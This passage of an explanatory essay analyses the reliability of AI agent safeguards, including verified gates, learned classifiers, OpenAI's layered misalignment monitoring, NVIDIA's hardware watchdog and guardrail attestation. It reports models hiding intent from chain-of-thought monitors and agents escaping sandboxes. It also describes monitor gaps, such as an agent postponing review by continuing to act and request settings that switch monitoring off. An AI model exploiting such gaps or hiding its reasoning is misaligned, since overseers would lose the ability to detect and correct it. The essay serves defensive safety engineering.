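| Send instructions for a weapon | Misses it | Permits, because the tool is on the list | Sent |
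| Read a file inside the folder | Gives no answer | Permits | Blocked |

A miss can't break the folder rule, but it still breaks the weapons rule.

Letting a classifier overrule a gate that seems too strict can be dangerous, because the gate may be right. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a similar problem on an Airbus A340. Two of its engines stopped over Europe in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the computer that displayed warnings ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them was wrongly counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

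Refusing an action can also cause harm. On another Airbus, in 1997, a monitor misclassified real sensor readings as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. Similarly, a classifier that stops an agent halfway through moving a database could leave things worse than if the agent had finished. Refuse-only classifiers suit tasks that can stop safely at any step.

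### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

A classifier can also help enforce the folder rule by catching forbidden requests that a flawed gate would permit. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how reliable such a pair can be. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might claim that its design has no faults.

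Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it never fails, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so they describe the simple channel as "possibly perfect" and give it a probability of being imperfect. In the present case the complex channel is the classifier, which misses a forbidden file request with probability *p_C*, and the simple channel is the gate, which is imperfect with probability *p_G*. The argument has four steps:

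1. A forbidden request gets through only if the classifier and the gate both fail on it.
2. A perfect gate never fails, so the gate can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. The chance of joint failure is therefore at most the chance that the classifier fails and the gate is imperfect.
4. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the gate and doesn't vary from request to request. Once *p_C* is known, learning that the gate is imperfect reveals nothing about whether the classifier will fail on this particular request, so the two probabilities multiply.

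*P(both fail) ≤ p_C × p_G*

If both probabilities are 1%, the chance of joint failure is at most 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. This figure combines a 99% chance that the gate is perfect and no forbidden request ever gets through with a 1% chance that it is flawed, in which case the bound assumes that it fails whenever the classifier does. It therefore doesn't mean that one forbidden request in 10,000 gets past every gate.

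The difference matters when someone keeps trying. Two independent classifiers that each miss 1% of requests would also have a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but they hold up much worse over many independent attempts:

| Attempts | Classifier and gate: highest chance of a success | Two independent classifiers: chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

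With the gate, the chance never rises above 1%, because extra attempts can't create a flaw that isn't there. The same limit applies to an adaptive attacker who can always fool the classifier. Against such an attacker, the classifier adds almost nothing to the folder rule. If many operators install the same gate, though, any flaw in it affects all of them.

The bound also needs an allowance for causes that defeat both channels together. The classifier and the gate might share a parser that misreads file paths, or their designers might share a misunderstanding about which files are secret. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* that such a cause exists, and assume that the system then always fails:

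*P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_C × p_G*

If *C* is 0.1%, the bound in the example rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and the shared parser would contribute ten times as much to it as everything else. For a well-engineered safety system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel and 1 in 100 for the imperfection of the simple one, which gives a bound of about 2 in 100,000. They admit that nobody has experience in assigning probabilities of imperfection. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to the remaining difficulty that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels may depend on each other.

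### Why the product does not extend to content rules

A proof is good evidence for perfection because it covers every request, but *p_G* must still include any doubt about the specification, compiler and hardware. Using the 10% chance of a wrong rule assumed earlier for a short gate would raise the bound from 0.01% to 0.1%, before accounting for any shared causes.

The claim of perfection doesn't hold for a learned classifier. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in the final tests invalidates that claim, and that the channel then has to be replaced. A classifier with a measured miss rate of 5% has already failed. Its probability of imperfection is 100%, so the formula shows only that adding it to another classifier won't raise the number of misses.

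The two channels must also enforce the same rule. The gate doesn't stop harmful messages to approved recipients, so its probability of imperfection for the weapons rule is also 100%. If the classifier misses 1% of requests for help with weapons, so does the combined system. An operator who multiplied that by the 1% for the gate's own rule would understate the risk a hundredfold.

Giving the gate a list of forbidden phrases wouldn't fix the calculation. The monitor that blanked the pilots' instruments followed its specification, which treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong notion for the link between a checkable property and the event it stands for, because the link may hold in some cases and fail in others, as it does for a list of phrases.

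### When classifiers share weaknesses

For content rules, then, an operator can only add more classifiers. If either of two classifiers can refuse a request, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it. If each has miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is:

*p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

Two classifiers that each miss 5% of cases will both miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, which is a twentieth of what one classifier misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about 2.6%, so adding the second classifier cuts misses by only about half.

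Correlations of this size can arise even if two teams work separately. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard, perhaps because they use code words. Each classifier misses half of the hard requests, chosen independently, and none of the easy ones, so each misses 5% of harmful requests overall. Both miss a quarter of the hard requests, which is 2.5% of the total and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Adding a third classifier of the same kind would reduce the share that all of them miss to 1.25%, a hundred times the 0.0125% expected if all misses were independent.

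Littlewood and Rushby describe this effect for ordinary software. Experiments have shown that separately developed programs can't be assumed to fail independently, because some inputs are harder for everyone. The same research found considerable benefits from diversity on average, but the benefit for a particular pair is hard to predict.

The simplest way to check whether two classifiers miss independently is to run both on the same harmful requests and count the ones that both miss. With 1,000 requests and a 5% miss rate for each classifier, independence predicts two or three joint misses, while a correlation of 0.5 predicts about 26. But joint misses may be more common under attack than in this test, because an attacker can search for texts that fool both classifiers.

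Nuclear engineers reduce common-cause failures by having different channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A monitor's developer can do something similar by combining a classifier that reads text with one that reads activations or network logs. Classifiers that depend on the same evidence can lose it together. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how a language model could detect cheating by reading another model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Penalising the model for thoughts about misbehaving didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. Every monitor that relied on the chain of thought would then lose that evidence.

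### The case for simple guards

Engineers who certify dangerous systems expect a near-complete understanding of every critical component, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they therefore propose placing as little trust as possible in learned parts and guarding them with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional software with strong assurance. They also warn that developers can't validate an assumption that learned components fail independently. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they criticize the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

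Their advice works well for the folder rule, where the guard needs no learned parts, but it is harder to follow when the guard has to interpret something. For example, a guard has to recognise pedestrians to keep a car from hitting them, or recognise weapon instructions to block them. A simple guard can still reduce the harm, for instance by capping the car's speed or limiting who receives the agent's messages.

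Learned monitors can also detect misbehaviour that nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. To block those failures with a gate, its author would have had to foresee them. This is a good reason to add learned monitors to a gate, but not to replace it.

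### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI relies heavily on learned monitors to detect misalignment, by which it means behaviour such as deception or unauthorised action. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on a post that the company published on 29 October 2026, the system has four layers:

- Activation probes look for worrying patterns inside the model.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use.
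- An investigating agent reconstructs the case and can run code in an isolated environment.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

This design requires more than one layer to flag a case. Most cases reach a later layer only if the earlier one flags them, so a miss at any layer can end the inquiry. Two layers that each miss 5% of cases would together miss 9.75% if the misses were independent, and about 7.4% at a correlation of 0.5. Correlation lowers the total because more of the misses fall on the same cases. Four independent layers with 5% miss rates would miss about 18.5%. The arrangement saves computation and reduces false alarms, but it can't catch cases that its first layer doesn't pass on.

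OpenAI partly addresses this by sending the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample recovers only one in 20 of the probes' misses, so it would lower a 5% miss rate to 4.75%. It is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss. If the probes passed a million items that included 200 cases of misbehaviour, the sample would contain about 10 of them, enough for a rough estimate, provided that the reviewer recognised them. If one agent misbehaved in 100 separate items, the sample would also have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

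NDTV Profit reports that the most sensitive work skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. This work consists of reinforcement learning training of frontier models and internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The reviewer checks each turn when it ends, and also whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations involved in the real incident. OpenAI reconstructed the incident itself and had already studied the attack when it strengthened the monitors, so the replay provides little evidence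 of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through address lookups, the gap mentioned earlier. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These times also come from OpenAI, whose post gives no detection rates, so an outsider can't tell how many other escapes the monitors would miss.

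Eighteen minutes may be quick enough to stop a long attack but not the theft of a password, which takes seconds. OpenAI's monitors mostly run alongside the agent without delaying its actions, although some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. The company also leaves a training run's rewards unchanged when a monitor flags the run, so that the model has less incentive to learn to hide its behavior. An operator therefore still needs a gate or sandbox to prevent irreversible actions.

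The response also depends on people being available. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. For most other traffic, OpenAI pages staff only during working hours, which would leave about three quarters of all hours without paging if the working week is 40 hours. It has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would extend the refuse-by-default rule from classifiers to people.

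For the policy that someone must stop an escaped agent before it does damage, the trusted computing base includes all the learned layers a case passes through, the code that sends them the agent's activity, the alert system and the staff who respond. The code proved to be a weak point. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the version in use up to 21 July. Diario TI lists three of their findings:

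- About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system skipped the points where agents summarised their work.
- The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act.
- Two settings in a request, which the sender controlled, switched off monitoring for new agents.

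All three are failures of complete mediation, and a better classifier would not have fixed any of them. Engineers can state the missing rule precisely (for example, no agent may take more than 20 actions until the monitor has received the previous ones), and a small verified program could enforce it.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one exploit could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Diario TI later reported that most of the repairs were complete and one was still under way. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the published summary.

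### NVIDIA's separate watchdog

NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, introduced in September 2026, puts a watchdog on separate hardware from the agent. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes the platform's two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in isolated environments and enforces rules about files, networks and processes. Sentry, the watchdog, runs on a BlueField-4 processor and can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

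In one of NVIDIA's designs, BlueField-4 sits on the path between the agent and its AI model, which lets Sentry monitor the agent independently. An agent that exploited a flaw like Copy Fail to take over the main computer's kernel would not automatically control Sentry. But a script the agent had already started might keep running without contacting the model, so checking only that path would not give complete mediation.

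The trusted computing base for the folder rule includes OpenShell and the operating system beneath it. If the operator relies on Sentry to contain an agent that has broken out of OpenShell, the base for that policy also includes the BlueField-4 chip, its software and the policies loaded onto it. This adds code to trust, but the separation may be worth it because an attacker would have to defeat two different machines. The description of Sentry's capabilities comes from NVIDIA, and Help Net Security's account contains no test results.

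### Proving which guardrail ran

People who use someone else's agent over the internet can't check whether the developer runs any monitor at all. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check. The developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. The environment computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the program that contains the guardrail, then signs a statement linking this hash to the user's request and the agent's response. The user compares the hash with one computed from the published code.

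This "proof" is a signed record of which program ran, not a formal proof that the program is correct. In simulated attacks, the check caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 changes to signed statements or responses. Responses took 25% to 38% longer to generate, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

The guardrail itself, Llama Guard 3, did much worse, catching only 54% of the unsafe examples in Jin and colleagues' test. A user could therefore receive a valid signature on a harmful response that the guardrail missed. A dishonest developer can also keep testing against the published guardrail until something gets through. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against advertising the method as a proof of safety.

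The method adds Amazon's isolation software, its signing keys and the program around the guardrail to the trusted computing base. In the experiments, the signature covered the code that called the classifier, Llama Guard 3, but not its weights, because the classifier ran on an outside service. The user therefore had to trust the service to run the right model. The surrounding program must also prevent the agent from running commands inside the protected area, where it could bypass the guardrail.

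Attestation would be more valuable for a verified gate than for a learned classifier. If a team published the gate's code, its proof and the hash of the compiled program, a user could use attestation to confirm that the program enforcing the folder rule was the one the team had verified. For the weapons rule, the user would learn only which classifier had made the decision.
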